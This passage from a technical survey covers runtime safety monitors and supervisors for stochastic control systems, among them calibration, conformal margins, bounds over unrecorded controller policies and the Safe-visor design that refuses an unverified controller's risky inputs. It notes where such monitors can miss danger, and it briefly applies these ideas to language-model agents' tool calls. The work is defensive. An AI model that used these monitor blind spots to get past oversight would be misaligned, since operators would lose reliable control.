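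### Models that err towards danger

It is safer for a model to overstate the risk than to understate it. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) calls a monitor calibrated if the system stays safe after a fraction $p$ of the occasions when the monitor reports a safety probability $p$. It calls the monitor conservative if that fraction is at least $p$.

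Their method assumes more knowledge than a fitted chain does, since the engineer has a model of the plant and knows the controller's rule. Only the sensor and state-estimate errors come from data. The test system is two water tanks, each of which holds 100 units and loses 4.3 per step. A controller can add 13.5 units to one tank at a time, and neither tank may run empty or overflow within the next ten steps.

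To make the calculation finite, they divide the water level into intervals of one unit. A tank with between 10 and 11 units and no inflow will have between 5.7 and 6.7 after the next step, so its level may be in either of two intervals. The model allows both, and the calculation always uses the more dangerous one, which makes the plant part of the model conservative. The results for 51,005 combinations of water levels and commands go into a table, which took about 24 hours to compute.

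At runtime the monitor does not know the exact levels, so a Bayesian filter assigns probabilities to the possible levels and updates them after each sensor reading. The monitor then averages the table's entries, weighted by these probabilities. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is conservative if the model is conservative and the filter's probabilities are calibrated. The proof also assumes that, once the true state is known, the monitor's estimate gives no further information about safety. The model's sensor part comes from 100 simulated trials and describes average behaviour, so they cannot prove that the whole model is conservative and instead test whether it is.

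The usual measure is the expected calibration error. An engineer sorts the predictions into bins by their value, compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed share of safe outcomes, and averages the differences:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar s_b\big|$$

where bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions, with average $\bar p_b$, and a share $\bar s_b$ of them turned out safe. In 500 trials of 50 steps, of which 74 ended in failure, the error was 0.0025. When the monitor used only the filter's average level and ignored its uncertainty, the error was 0.0157. Counting only the bins where the monitor was too confident of safety, the figures were 0.0009 and 0.0082.

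Cleaveland and colleagues also measure how well the monitor separates safe from dangerous moments, because a monitor can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. For example, a monitor that always reported the overall frequency of safe outcomes would be perfectly calibrated but would never warn of anything. Given one safe moment and one dangerous one, the monitor assigns the higher safety probability to the safe one about 87% of the time, nearly the same as a version that is given the true water levels.

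A barrier function gives a cautious bound without dividing the states into intervals. It is a function $v(x)$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next while the system is safe. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $x$ is then at most $v(x)$. If it were higher, the runs that reach an unsafe state would alone raise the average of $v$ above $v(x)$, which the last condition rules out.

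Feng, An and Xu (2025), in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, extend this to a monitor that learns only roughly where the system is, for example that the state at step 5 was in a certain region. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$\Pr(\text{safe} \mid \text{observations}) = 1 - \frac{\Pr(\text{violation and observations})}{\Pr(\text{observations})} \ge 1 - \frac{p}{q}$$

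where $p$ is an upper bound on the numerator and $q$ a lower bound on the denominator. The slow part of the work, finding $v$, happens in advance. After each observation, a backward recursion updates $p$ and $q$ and sets their values to zero for any path that misses the observed region.

The new bound can be higher or lower than the old one. After five observations, it rose from 0.436 to 0.873 on one of the benchmarks that Feng and colleagues used, and fell from 0.704 to 0.124 on another. A fall may mean that the system has moved somewhere dangerous, or only that the bound has become loose. A small error in $p$ has a larger effect when the observations are unlikely. If $p$ is too high by 0.01, the bound drops by 5 percentage points when $q$ is 0.2 and by 50 points when $q$ is 0.02.

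The method requires a known policy that depends only on the state, and a known disturbance distribution. An engineer could replace the policy with a learned model, but the bound would then be only as reliable as that model. When the policy depends only on the state and the monitor receives exact states, earlier observations add no information, and $1 - v(x)$ at the current state is already a valid bound.

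### Predicting safety directly from images

When a car steers by camera, its monitor receives thousands of pixels instead of a short list of states. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, train neural networks to predict from recent images whether such a system will be safe a given number of steps later. They use two simulated systems, a racing car that must stay on its track and a cart that must keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright. The networks predict safety only at that future step, so a car that leaves the track and returns before then counts as safe.

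Mao and colleagues compared several designs. The simplest is a single network that predicts safety directly from images. The others first forecast the future image, or a compressed version of it, and then predict safety from the forecast. The single network did better over long horizons, contrary to the researchers' expectations, because the forecasts became less coherent the further ahead they reached. For the single network, training for one particular controller made no significant difference compared with training on several controllers with their actions included, although the researchers had expected the controller-specific version to do better.

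A network's raw score is a poor estimate of probability. In this study, the scores were too extreme in both directions, so they were corrected on separate data. The method that worked best for the car, isotonic regression, replaces each score with an observed frequency of safe outcomes and never gives a higher score a lower frequency. Over long horizons, the corrected probabilities remained more reliable than simple predictions of safe or unsafe.

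Anyone who reuses such a probability should check how often failures occurred in the data. Mao and colleagues balanced their training and test sets so that half the examples were unsafe. Suppose a predictor calibrated on balanced data reports a 20% chance of failure. If only 1% of situations in real use lead to failure, the same evidence implies a chance of about 0.25%.

A calibrated predictor can also be far off in particular states. Suppose the example plant runs with the controller that chooses "hard" in both G and B, and the two states look the same on camera. A predictor that reports a 34% chance of failure for both states after "go" is perfectly calibrated, even though the true chance is 5% in G and 60% in B.

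### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the past errors of almost any predictor into a margin for its next prediction. It needs no model of the system and requires only that the new run and the earlier ones be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely. Independent runs under unchanged conditions satisfy this. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues applied it to runtime verification in 2022, and it has since become common there.

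Suppose a predictor uses data from the first hour of a run in the heated room to forecast the safety margin for the rest of the run. The margin is the smallest distance between the temperature and its limits, and it is negative if the temperature crosses one. The engineer holds out $n$ logged runs from training. For each run, the score $R_i$ is the forecast margin minus the actual margin, so a high score means the forecast was too optimistic.

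Now a new run begins, with a score $R_{n+1}$ that nobody knows yet. Because the runs are exchangeable, this score is equally likely to take any rank among all $n+1$ scores, if there are no ties. The probability that it is no larger than the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ known scores, $R_{(k)}$, is therefore $k/(n+1)$. To make this at least $1-\delta$, the engineer chooses

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

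where the brackets mean rounding up. (Ties can only raise the probability.)

For 99 runs at 95%, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$. The engineer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest, which is the fifth largest. If that score is 0.3 °C, the monitor subtracts 0.3 °C from every forecast, and with probability 95% the next run's actual margin will be at least as large as the reduced forecast. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 runs, because with fewer, $k$ is larger than the number of scores.

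The 95% is an average over runs and over possible sets of calibration runs. The margin from any particular set of 99 may cover somewhat more or less than 95% of future runs, and the chance that it covers less is about 44%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence, in the sense of the previous section, that the margin covers at least 95% of future runs would use the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th.

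The average can also hide a state in which the forecast often fails. Suppose someone opens a window in one run in ten, and the margin of 0.3 °C covers all the other runs but only half of those with an open window. The margin still covers the promised 95% of runs overall, but when a monitor detects an open window, the forecast has a 50% chance of failing.

Something similar happens if the monitor reports "safe" only when the forecast exceeds 0.3 °C. The guarantee is that at most 5% of all runs receive this report and then fail. If only one run in ten receives the report, up to half of those runs could fail without breaking the guarantee. The probability that a run declared safe stays safe can therefore be below 95%.

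If the monitor makes a new forecast at each of the room's 40 steps, the guarantee holds for each step separately, but the chance that all 40 forecasts are right may be much lower. Dividing the permitted 5% among the steps would solve this, but it requires at least 799 calibration runs. Using the largest error within each run as that run's score is usually better. Then 99 runs are again enough for a 95% guarantee over the whole run, but the margin is wider.

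Mao and colleagues apply the technique to the calibration error itself. They sort their predictions into bins, draw many random samples from each bin, and record the difference between each sample's average prediction and its share of safe outcomes. The conformal bound on this difference averages 0.022 for the racing car and 0.0041 for the cart. These bounds are small, but they apply only to averages within a bin, so two images that both receive a prediction of 0.90 could have true chances of staying safe of 0.80 and 1.00.

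(Their printed algorithm chooses the rank from $M/2+1$, where $M$ is the number of samples. With all $M$ errors in the list, this would cover only about half of new ones. The factor probably comes from a version of the method that splits its data in two. In their reported example the bounds contain more than 95% of the errors, which fits the usual rank from $M+1$.)

None of these guarantees hold if the new run comes from different conditions than the calibration runs. A later section covers conformal methods for that case.

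### Extrapolating from the last few states

A monitor can also predict without any log of earlier runs. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2025) extends the system's recent path with a Taylor polynomial, a curve built from the current value and its rates of change. The monitor estimates these rates from differences between the latest states, then checks whether the extended path enters an unsafe state.

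Suppose the last three temperatures in the heated room were 19.8, 19.7 and 19.5 °C. The latest change is −0.2, and it is 0.1 lower than the change before it. The prediction for $m$ steps ahead is

$$19.5 - 0.2\,m - \tfrac{0.1}{2}\,m^2$$

which gives 19.25 °C after one step and 18.9 °C after two, below the limit of 19 °C. A straight line through the last two readings would cross the limit only at the third step.

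For a polynomial of degree $l$ and readings taken every $\tau$ seconds, the error $m$ steps ahead is at most

$$\frac{B_{l+1}}{(l+1)!}\,(m\tau)^{l+1} + O(\tau)$$

where $B_{l+1}$ bounds the size of the path's derivative of order $l+1$ over that period. The first term comes from cutting off the polynomial and grows quickly with distance. The remaining part comes from estimating the rates of change, and shrinks in proportion to $\tau$. If the predicted path stays further from danger than the total error bound, the system is certain to be safe at the steps checked. But the monitor has to know bounds on the derivatives, which the recorded states alone do not supply. The result is a predicted path with an error bound, and it contains no probability.

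Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fighter jet and on model racing cars with 70 different controllers. They compared it with the common assumption of constant velocity. When predicting half a second ahead for cars that follow a planned path, the method detected 99.9% of dangerous moments, against 95.4% for constant velocity, and had fewer false alarms. For cars that steer towards the widest gap, it detected 99.3% against 80.8% but had more false alarms, because these cars move less smoothly. At one second ahead, nearly two thirds of its alarms for those cars were false.

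Extrapolation from recent readings is weakest when the controller acts suddenly. If a thermostat will switch the heater on at 19.2 °C, the temperature may never reach 18.9 °C, but the last three readings give no sign of this. They also give no sign that a controller is about to do something dangerous for the first time. If logged runs are available, an engineer can use the errors of past extrapolations as conformal scores. This gives a margin with a known success rate over runs and does not require smooth motion, but the margin will be wide if the controller often acts suddenly.

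## Bounds over every policy that fits the record

A learned predictor estimates the controller's input in unrecorded states by generalising from recorded ones. An engineer with an accurate model of the plant can instead bound the failure probability by considering every policy that fits the record. Such a policy applies the recorded input wherever the log has one and may apply any input the plant accepts everywhere else. The true failure probability lies between the lowest and highest failure probabilities among these policies.

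Nobody could try these policies one by one. Zhong and colleagues divide the settings of the room's heater into 25 levels. Even if the controller is stationary and a 40-step run visits 40 different temperature cells, the other 1,960 cells allow $25^{1960}$ policies. Two passes of the backward recursion cover them all. Let $U_k(x)$ contain only the recorded input if the log has one for state $x$ at step $k$, and every possible input otherwise. Then, for safe states,

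$$\overline V_k(x)=\max_{u\in U_k(x)}\sum_{x'} T(x'\mid x,u)\,\overline V_{k+1}(x')$$

$$\underline V_k(x)=\min_{u\in U_k(x)}\sum_{x'} T(x'\mid x,u)\,\underline V_{k+1}(x')$$

and both values are 1 in unsafe states, as before. The first line has the same form as the recursion that Baheri and Wei run over a list of permitted tool calls in each state. A recorded input amounts to a list with one entry.

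The true value lies between the worst-case and best-case values at every step. All three are equal at the horizon, and if the true value lies between the other two at step $k+1$, it also does at step $k$, because the controller's actual input is in $U_k(x)$. The interval can't be narrowed without further assumptions, because the maximizing inputs form a policy that fits the record, and so do the minimizing inputs.

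If the policy is stationary, the interval is still correct but may be wider than necessary. The recursion may use different inputs for the same unvisited state at different steps, which a stationary policy would never do.

### What each assumption contributes

The log of the small example plant holds three runs with "go" at the start and "hard" in G, and no visit to B.

| Assumption about the next run | Lowest failure probability | Highest |
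|---|---|---|
| Same input as before at the start and in G | 0.1225 | 0.3725 |
| "Go" at the start, any input in G | 0.10 | 0.3725 |
| Any input anywhere | 0 | 0.3725 |

The first row applies to a deterministic, stationary controller. Only its input in B is unknown, and the interval is 0.25 wide because half of all runs reach B and the two inputs there differ by 0.50 in risk. If the controller might choose "gentle" in G next time, the lower end falls by 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225. If it might also choose "stop", the lower end falls to zero. The upper end stays the same only because the logged inputs were the most dangerous.

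The engineer can use these differences to see where more information would help most. The difference for learning the controller's input in B is 0.25, about eleven times the difference for confirming that it will repeat its input in G.

The second row also describes a run in progress, just after the monitor has seen "go" but before the plant has responded. For a language-model agent, the last row is the safest choice because the agent may read a different transcript in the same state and choose a different tool call. The record of earlier runs then has no effect on the bound.

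Noisy sensors widen the range further. Suppose the readings show only that "go" has led to either G or B. The probability of B is then 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and if the controller still chooses "hard" in G, the risk at the next step is between 8% and 34%. In longer runs, each way of filling in the unknown inputs can give different probabilities for the present state. Junges and colleagues show that tracking all of them may take memory that grows exponentially with the length of the run. They instead expand the model along the observed readings and compute the highest conditional risk directly, in polynomial time.

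### Ignorance and sampling error

The interval from 0.1225 to 0.3725 reflects uncertainty about which inputs the controller applies in states the log does not cover, so it shrinks only when the log gains inputs from those states. A confidence interval instead reflects random variation between runs and shrinks as runs accumulate. Ten thousand more runs through G would leave the interval over policies unchanged, while a single visit to B would reduce it to one number if the controller is deterministic and stationary.

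Both kinds of uncertainty can be present at once. Suppose that the controller always chooses "go" but picks its inputs in G and B at random, with fixed probabilities, and that an operator takes over whenever the plant enters B, so the log never contains the controller's input there. After three visits to G, all with "hard", the 95% lower bound on the probability of "hard" in G is 0.37, and the lowest plausible failure probability is 0.108. After 300 such visits, these figures rise to 0.99 and 0.1223. The highest plausible failure probability stays at 0.3725 however long the log becomes.

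Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, study the same difficulty in judging a new decision rule from records of an old one. If the old rule never took a certain action for certain people, the records contain no outcomes for that combination. An analyst can then only bound the new rule's average outcome, and even infinite data would not make the bounds meet. When the analyst knows only the lowest and highest possible outcomes, these are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. The interval over policies is the counterpart of Manski bounds for a controller.

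Continuous states make the problem worse because, in the heated room, a later run has zero probability of hitting a recorded temperature exactly, except at the start. The record therefore determines almost none of the inputs that the controller will apply in that run. Dividing the room's range into 2,000 cells avoids this, but only by assuming that the controller applies the same input throughout each 0.001 °C cell. Any stronger conclusion requires a stronger assumption about how inputs in different states are related.

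### Inputs that vary smoothly

A common assumption is that similar states receive similar inputs. The Lipschitz condition makes this precise:

$$|\pi(x)-\pi(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$$

where $d$ is the distance between two states and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the input may change. If the log contains inputs $u_i$ in states $x_i$, the input in an unvisited state must satisfy

$$\max_i\,\big[u_i-L\,d(x,x_i)\big]\;\le\;\pi(x)\;\le\;\min_i\,\big[u_i+L\,d(x,x_i)\big]$$

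The engineer uses this range as $U_k(x)$ and runs the two recursions as before. Khan and colleagues apply the condition to average outcomes instead of inputs and show that unvisited points place no further limits on each other. This also holds for inputs, so the engineer can calculate the range for each state separately.

For example, suppose the log shows a heater setting of 0.40 at 19.4 °C and 0.30 at 20.0 °C, and the engineer wants to know what the controller will do at 19.2 °C. If $L$ is 0.5 per degree, the nearer record allows 0.40 ± 0.10, or 0.30 to 0.50. The other record allows −0.10 to 0.70, so it doesn't narrow the range. In Zhong and colleagues' model of the room, a setting of $u$ takes the temperature from 19.2 °C to an average of 18.76 + 1.54$u$ °C after one step, with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. The table gives the resulting chance that the room is below its limit of 19 °C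 at the next step.

| Assumption | Setting at 19.2 °C | Chance of being too cold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.60 | 0.03% to 89% |
| $L$ = 1 per degree | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.03% to 38% |
| $L$ = 0.5 per degree | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.4% to 14% |
| Never heats less when colder | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.03% to 3% |

The last row uses monotonicity, which Khan and colleagues also consider. This assumption gives the lowest upper limit here and requires no value for $L$. It also allows sudden jumps in the assumed direction, so an ordinary thermostat satisfies it.

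Over several steps, the recursion may combine inputs that no smooth policy would choose together. Too little heat is dangerous near 19 °C and too much is dangerous near 21 °C, so the worst case may use the lowest allowed setting in one cell and the highest in the next. The resulting bound is valid but may not be the tightest.

Choosing $L$ is difficult. In the two records above, the setting changed by 0.10 over 0.6 degrees, which rules out any $L$ below 0.17 per degree but sets no upper limit. Even thousands of records may not reveal that $L$ is too small. Khan and colleagues tested the condition on a standard yeast data set with $L=2$. The fitted outcomes were consistent with the condition in nearly every trial with up to 4,000 records, but in only 11% of trials with 10,000.

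Some tasks are safe only if the controller can change its action abruptly. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) consider a car with an obstacle directly ahead. The car should pass on the left if it starts slightly left of centre and on the right if it starts slightly right. If its steering varies continuously with starting position, it must hit the obstacle from some position in between. In their simulations, a controller that could switch abruptly passed safely from the centre and from 1 cm to either side, and a continuous one did not. A real robot with a continuous controller avoided a box when it started from the side but hit it when it started from the middle.

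If the safe controller steers 0.1 radians left at one of those positions and 0.1 radians right at the other, $L$ must be at least 10 radians per metre. A record from 10 cm away then allows a full radian of steering in either direction, so it is useless. A smaller $L$ would exclude the safe controller, and in other tasks the same mistake would exclude a dangerous one. A neural network with continuous outputs satisfies the condition for some $L$, but that value can be enormous near a decision boundary. For tool calls, the condition is hard to state because there is no natural distance between "read file" and "delete file".

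### A restricted set of inputs

The engineer can also narrow the interval by ruling out inputs. For example, if the plant blocks "hard" in B, "gentle" is the only input left there, and the stationary controller's failure probability is exactly 0.1225. This restriction assumes nothing about how inputs in different states are related, so a sudden change in the controller's behaviour cannot violate it as long as something outside the controller enforces it. The heater's maximum of 0.60 is a physical limit of this kind. Baheri and Wei enforce their restriction with a filter between the agent and its tools.

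Ruling out an input because it never occurred in the log is much riskier. The three example runs contain only "go" and "hard". If the engineer assumed that the controller never uses anything else, the interval would shrink to 0.3725, even if the controller is actually gentle in B and fails in only 12% of runs. With a different plant, the same assumption could exclude the dangerous input. A neural controller may use an input for the first time when it crosses a decision boundary. For a language-model agent, even an enforced list can be too coarse, since "delete" with a new path may do far more harm than any deletion in the log.

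### A prior over policies

Bayesian methods replace the range of possible policies with a probability distribution over them. In the example, if the engineer gives probability $p$ to "hard" in B, the average failure probability is 0.1225 + 0.25$p$. The engineer can use the three runs to estimate $p$ only with a belief about how G and B are related. If the engineer has examined ten similar controllers that chose "hard" in G, and eight of them also chose it in B, setting $p=0.8$ gives an average failure probability of 0.3225. The evidence for this $p$ comes from the other ten controllers and could mislead if the new network's decision boundary is in a different place.

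When a run can visit a state repeatedly, the average should be computed with the controller held fixed throughout each run. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the controller has a fault that always causes failure in a particular state, and each run visits that state ten times. The average failure probability is 10%, because the fault is either present for the whole run or absent for the whole run. Randomly choosing again at each visit whether the controller has the fault would give 65%.

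For continuous inputs, engineers often use a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which nearby states tend to have similar values. A kernel $\kappa(x,x')$ sets how strongly the inputs in two states should resemble each other. With recorded inputs $Y$ and a prior mean of $m$, the prediction for state $x$ has mean and variance

$$\mu(x)=m+K_x(K+\lambda I)^{-1}(Y-m)$$

$$\sigma^2(x)=\kappa(x,x)-K_x(K+\lambda I)^{-1}K_x^{\top}$$

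where $K$ holds the kernel values between recorded states, $K_x$ those between $x$ and each recorded state, and $\lambda$ allows for noise in the records.

This example uses the same two heater records, with a prior mean of 0.30, a prior standard deviation of 0.15 and no noise. The squared-exponential kernel makes the correlation between two inputs $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ is a length the engineer chooses. If $\ell$ is 0.5 °C, the 95% range for the setting at 19.2 °C is 0.31 to 0.50, almost the same as with $L=0.5$. If $\ell$ is 0.1 °C, the range is 0.02 to 0.60, which covers nearly all the heater's possible settings.

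The variance formula does not contain $Y$, so unless the engineer refits the kernel, the stated uncertainty depends on where the records are and not on how much their inputs vary. With records of steering left and right on either side of the obstacle, the process would predict steering straight ahead, with high confidence if the records are close together.

Error bounds for Gaussian processes also rely on smoothness. *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) uses such a bound when learning an unknown plant, a problem covered in a later section. With a chosen probability, the true function lies within a fixed multiple of $\sigma(x)$ of the predicted mean everywhere in a bounded region. However, the engineer has to know a limit on the function's size in a norm set by the kernel, and this limit implies a Lipschitz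 condition. If applied to a policy, the bound would exclude any controller whose output jumps.

### A policy learned by imitation

An engineer can also train a copy of the controller on the recorded states and inputs, then run the backward recursion on the copy. This assumes that the copy would choose the same inputs as the controller in unvisited states, or that its mistakes there would not affect the result.

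With a finite set of inputs, the rate at which the copy disagrees with the real controller limits the error. Suppose they disagree on an average fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps, in states the real controller visits. The probability of any disagreement in a run of $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. Without a disagreement, the same disturbances produce the same run with either one, so the two failure probabilities differ by at most $H\varepsilon$. For 40 steps and a disagreement rate of 1%, this bound is 40 percentage points. If the copy agrees with the controller throughout 300 new, independent runs, the difference is at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, by the same $3/n$ rule as for counting safe runs.

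This argument fails for continuous inputs, because the copy is almost never exactly right. A small error moves the plant slightly off the recorded path, where the copy may make a larger error. If the deviation grows by 10% per step, an error of 0.01 °C becomes 0.45 °C after 40 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the original controller is smooth and the plant is stable (it recovers from disturbances by itself). The proof covers smooth, deterministic copies and assumes that the learner does not know the plant. An engineer who knows the plant may be able to avoid the problem, though this could take a lot of computation.

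*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) reports that two common robotics techniques also help. With the first, action chunking, the copy can choose several inputs at a time if the plant is stable, and apply them without checking the state in between. This prevents the copy's reactions to its own errors from destabilising the plant. The analysis covers plants without random disturbances. In a noisy plant, such a copy would not reproduce the controller's reactions to disturbances during each sequence.

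The other technique also works for unstable plants that the original controller stabilises. An operator adds small random changes to the controller's inputs while recording, so that the log includes the controller's recoveries from small deviations. The operator does not need to query the controller at particular states. But the failure rate in these runs may differ from the rate in normal use, and the added noise is itself a risk.

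Abrupt controllers are still hard to copy. A network trained to minimise squared error on examples of steering left and right from nearly the same position will tend to average them and steer straight ahead. Even a copy that can switch abruptly may switch in the wrong place if the log has few records near the boundary. In the example plant, small deviations around G would not show what the controller does in B, so the copy's input there would depend on how the engineer trained it.

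## Accepting or refusing inputs when a safe fallback exists

A monitor that only watches has to allow for anything the controller might do in B. A supervisor can replace the controller's inputs, so it can instead wait until the controller proposes an input and refuse it if the risk is too high. This requires a fallback controller with known failure probabilities, and therefore an accurate model of the plant. (The next section covers filters that work without one.) The resulting guarantee applies to the controller and supervisor together, and does not show how safe the controller would be alone.

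The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. A Simplex system lets an unverified controller run until the plant is about to leave a recovery region, a set of states from which a verified controller can keep it safe. In 2019, Zhong and colleagues noted that existing designs of this kind assumed either no disturbances or bounded ones. With unbounded noise there may be no recovery region, so the supervisor has to limit the probability that the system becomes unsafe. They call their design Safe-visor, after its two parts, the safety advisor (the fallback controller) and the supervisor.

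### How the supervisor decides

The operator first chooses a tolerated risk $\rho$, the highest acceptable failure probability for the whole run. The design then works as follows.

1. The engineer builds a finite model of the plant by dividing the states and inputs into cells and choosing a representative point in each. For every cell and input, the model gives the probability of moving to each other cell. A single extra state stands for everything unsafe.
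2. A backward recursion over this model gives the fallback's failure probability, $V_k^{\min}(x)$, for every cell and step, together with the fallback's best input there.
3. During a run, the supervisor keeps one number, $P_k$, which starts at 1. After each step, it multiplies $P_k$ by the probability that the plant would survive that step, given the state and the input applied.
4. When the controller proposes an input $u$, the supervisor computes the risk of applying it once and then using the fallback for the rest of the run:

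$$r_k(x_k,u)=\sum_{x'}T(x'\mid x_k,u)\,V_{k+1}^{\min}(x')$$

5. It accepts the input if

$$P_k\,\big(1-r_k(x_k,u)\big)\ge 1-\rho$$

and otherwise applies the fallback's input. The controller can make a new proposal at the next step.

The sum in step 4 includes the unsafe state, where $V^{\min}$ is 1, so it covers the risk of failing immediately. $P_k$ records the risks already taken. A run that has survived a 5% risk continues with $P_k = 0.95$, even though it is still safe.

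In the heated room, for example, the tolerated risk is 1% and the run starts at 19.01 °C. If the controller proposes leaving the heater off, the supervisor refuses, because the room would have about a 98% chance of being too cold at the next step. The fallback heats almost as much as it can, which still leaves a 0.8% chance that the room is too cold. If the room stays warm enough, $P_1$ is about 0.992, and the supervisor then accepts only inputs with a risk of at most about 0.2%. Leaving the heater off meets this limit easily at 20.5 °C but not at 20.0 °C, where the chance of being too cold at the next step is about 0.4%.

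This test uses no information about what the controller would do in unvisited states. The probability of surviving the whole run is an average over the possible states at step 1, then over those at step 2, and so on. Zhong and colleagues replace each average with its lowest term, which can't raise the result. The survival probability is therefore at least the product along the least favourable history. If every possible history passed the test in step 5, the risk of the whole run would be at most $\rho$. The supervisor would apply the same test wherever the plant went, so it seems to guarantee this bound without knowing the policy. The controller could be a neural network or a program with memory, and its inputs could change with time.

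The test is also quick. Updating $P_k$ takes one multiplication, and computing $r_k$ takes about one multiplication per cell, or 2,000 for the room. Building the finite model and running the recursion are slow, but an engineer does both in advance. That work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Two variables with 2,000 cells each would need four million cells.

### Two simulated tests

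Zhong and colleagues tested the supervisor on the room and on a stretch of road with a traffic light at one entrance. Traffic density on the road must stay below 20 for 8,186 steps of six seconds, or about 13.6 hours. They deliberately chose bad controllers. One never turns the heater on, and the other switches the light between red and green at every step, whatever the traffic. They simulated each arrangement a million times.

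| | Heated room | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Target for safe runs | 99% | 99.95% |
| Safe runs, controller alone | 0% | 0% |
| Safe runs, fallback alone | 99.18% | 99.989% |
| Safe runs, controller with supervisor | 99.02% | 99.958% |
| Share of controller's inputs accepted | 19.12% | 8.51% |
| Average time per check | 33.42 µs | 31.83 µs |

Both results met their targets narrowly. In the room example, the fallback alone failed in 0.82% of runs, 0.18 percentage points below the tolerated 1%. The supervised system failed in 0.98% of runs and used the controller's input in about 8 of the 40 steps.

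(The printed settings for the road do not reproduce these results. With the light always red, they give an average density of 15 with a standard deviation of about 1.8. The density would then exceed 20 in about 0.2% of steps, and almost every run of 8,186 steps would fail even with the best possible control. One of the settings, perhaps the noise variance, is probably a misprint. The settings for the room do agree with the reported figure for the fallback.)

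### Specifications with order, and models that are only approximate

The 2019 guarantee covers only the finite model, and the simulations are the only evidence that the real room behaves much like that 2,000-cell model. In their 2021 paper, Zhong and colleagues accounted for this difference in the guarantee and extended the design to specifications that an automaton can express.

They run the finite model alongside the plant and require the two to stay close. If their outputs are within a distance $\varepsilon$ at one step, they must be within $\varepsilon$ at the next with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an automaton that accepts bad prefixes, the fallback's failure probability becomes

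$$V_k(\hat x,q)=\delta+(1-\delta)\,\min_{\hat u}\sum_{\hat x'}\hat T(\hat x'\mid\hat x,\hat u)\,\max_{q'}V_{k+1}(\hat x',q')$$

where $\hat x$ and $\hat u$ are the state and input of the finite model, and $q$ is the state of the automaton. The recursion treats every loss of closeness as a failure, which adds the $\delta$. The maximum covers every automaton state $q'$ that the plant could have reached while within $\varepsilon$ of the finite model. If the model's gap between two cars is 2.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, the real gap may or may not be below 3, so the recursion assumes whichever is worse.

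The supervisor now makes two checks. It first checks whether any input to the finite model would keep the model close to the plant if the plant received the controller's proposed input. If none would, it refuses the proposal immediately. Otherwise it estimates the risk much as before, with a factor of $1-\delta$ at each step. If several model inputs would work, it uses the one with the highest estimated risk.

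Allowing some error makes larger problems manageable. The two-car system has three variables, the gap and the two speeds. Dividing it directly into cells gives a million states and needs about 149,000 gigabytes of memory. Zhong and colleagues reduced the system to a single variable with 101 states, which needs 1.55 megabytes, but they had to accept an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.8 and a $\delta$ of 0.01. To be sure that the real gap is at most 3, the model's gap has to be at most about 2.2, and each step can take up to one percentage point from the tolerated 10%.

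Their other test was an electric motor that must keep its speed and current within limits for seven minutes, or 21,000 steps. Once the speed nears the middle of its range, it must stay within a narrower one. The controller was a neural network they had trained by reinforcement learning to follow a target speed. Here $\delta$ is zero even though the noise is unbounded, because the finite model receives the same noise as the plant and the two move together.

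For the motor, increasing the number of states from 101 to 3,601 reduced $\varepsilon$ from 0.50 to 0.08 and only about doubled the time per check, from 0.24 to 0.50 milliseconds. The finer model also gave a smaller upper bound on the failure probability with the fallback in control.

*Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) adds an opponent, here a ground vehicle followed by a small quadrotor helicopter. The quadrotor must stay within half a metre of the vehicle along each of two axes for one minute. The vehicle can choose any acceleration within limits, including one meant to cause a failure. The fallback therefore minimises the highest risk that any choice by the vehicle could produce, and the supervisor uses the same worst case in its check.

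The table gives the simulation results, each from 100,000 runs. The controllers for the cars and the quadrotor chose their inputs at random.

| Test | Target for safe runs | Controller alone | With supervisor | Inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | 90% | 55.87% | Target met | 27.27% |
| Motor | 99.9% | 0% | 100% | 84.73% |
| Quadrotor, east–west | 99% | 0% | 100% | 70.51% |
| Quadrotor, north–south | 99% | 0% | 100% | 70.03% |

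For the motor, 100,000 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 0.003% on the failure probability, well below the tolerated 0.1%. The acceptance rate is also the most encouraging of the group, because this controller was performing a useful task and the supervisor rarely refused its inputs.

A flight with a real quadrotor was less encouraging. Its controller, a neural network trained in simulation, flew worse on the real quadrotor because the training model did not match it. The supervisor kept the quadrotor within the permitted range, which it left when flown without the supervisor. However, the supervisor accepted only 2.5% of the controller's inputs on one axis and 8% on the other, so nearly all the inputs applied came from the fallback. Each check took about 4 milliseconds, with 100 milliseconds between inputs.

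### A gap in the guarantee

We can check the safety theorem by hand on the small example plant. The papers allow every input in every state, so we treat "go" and "hard" as one input, and "stop" and "gentle" as the other. Suppose the tolerated risk is 0.10 and the controller first proposes "go", then "hard" in G or "gentle" in B.

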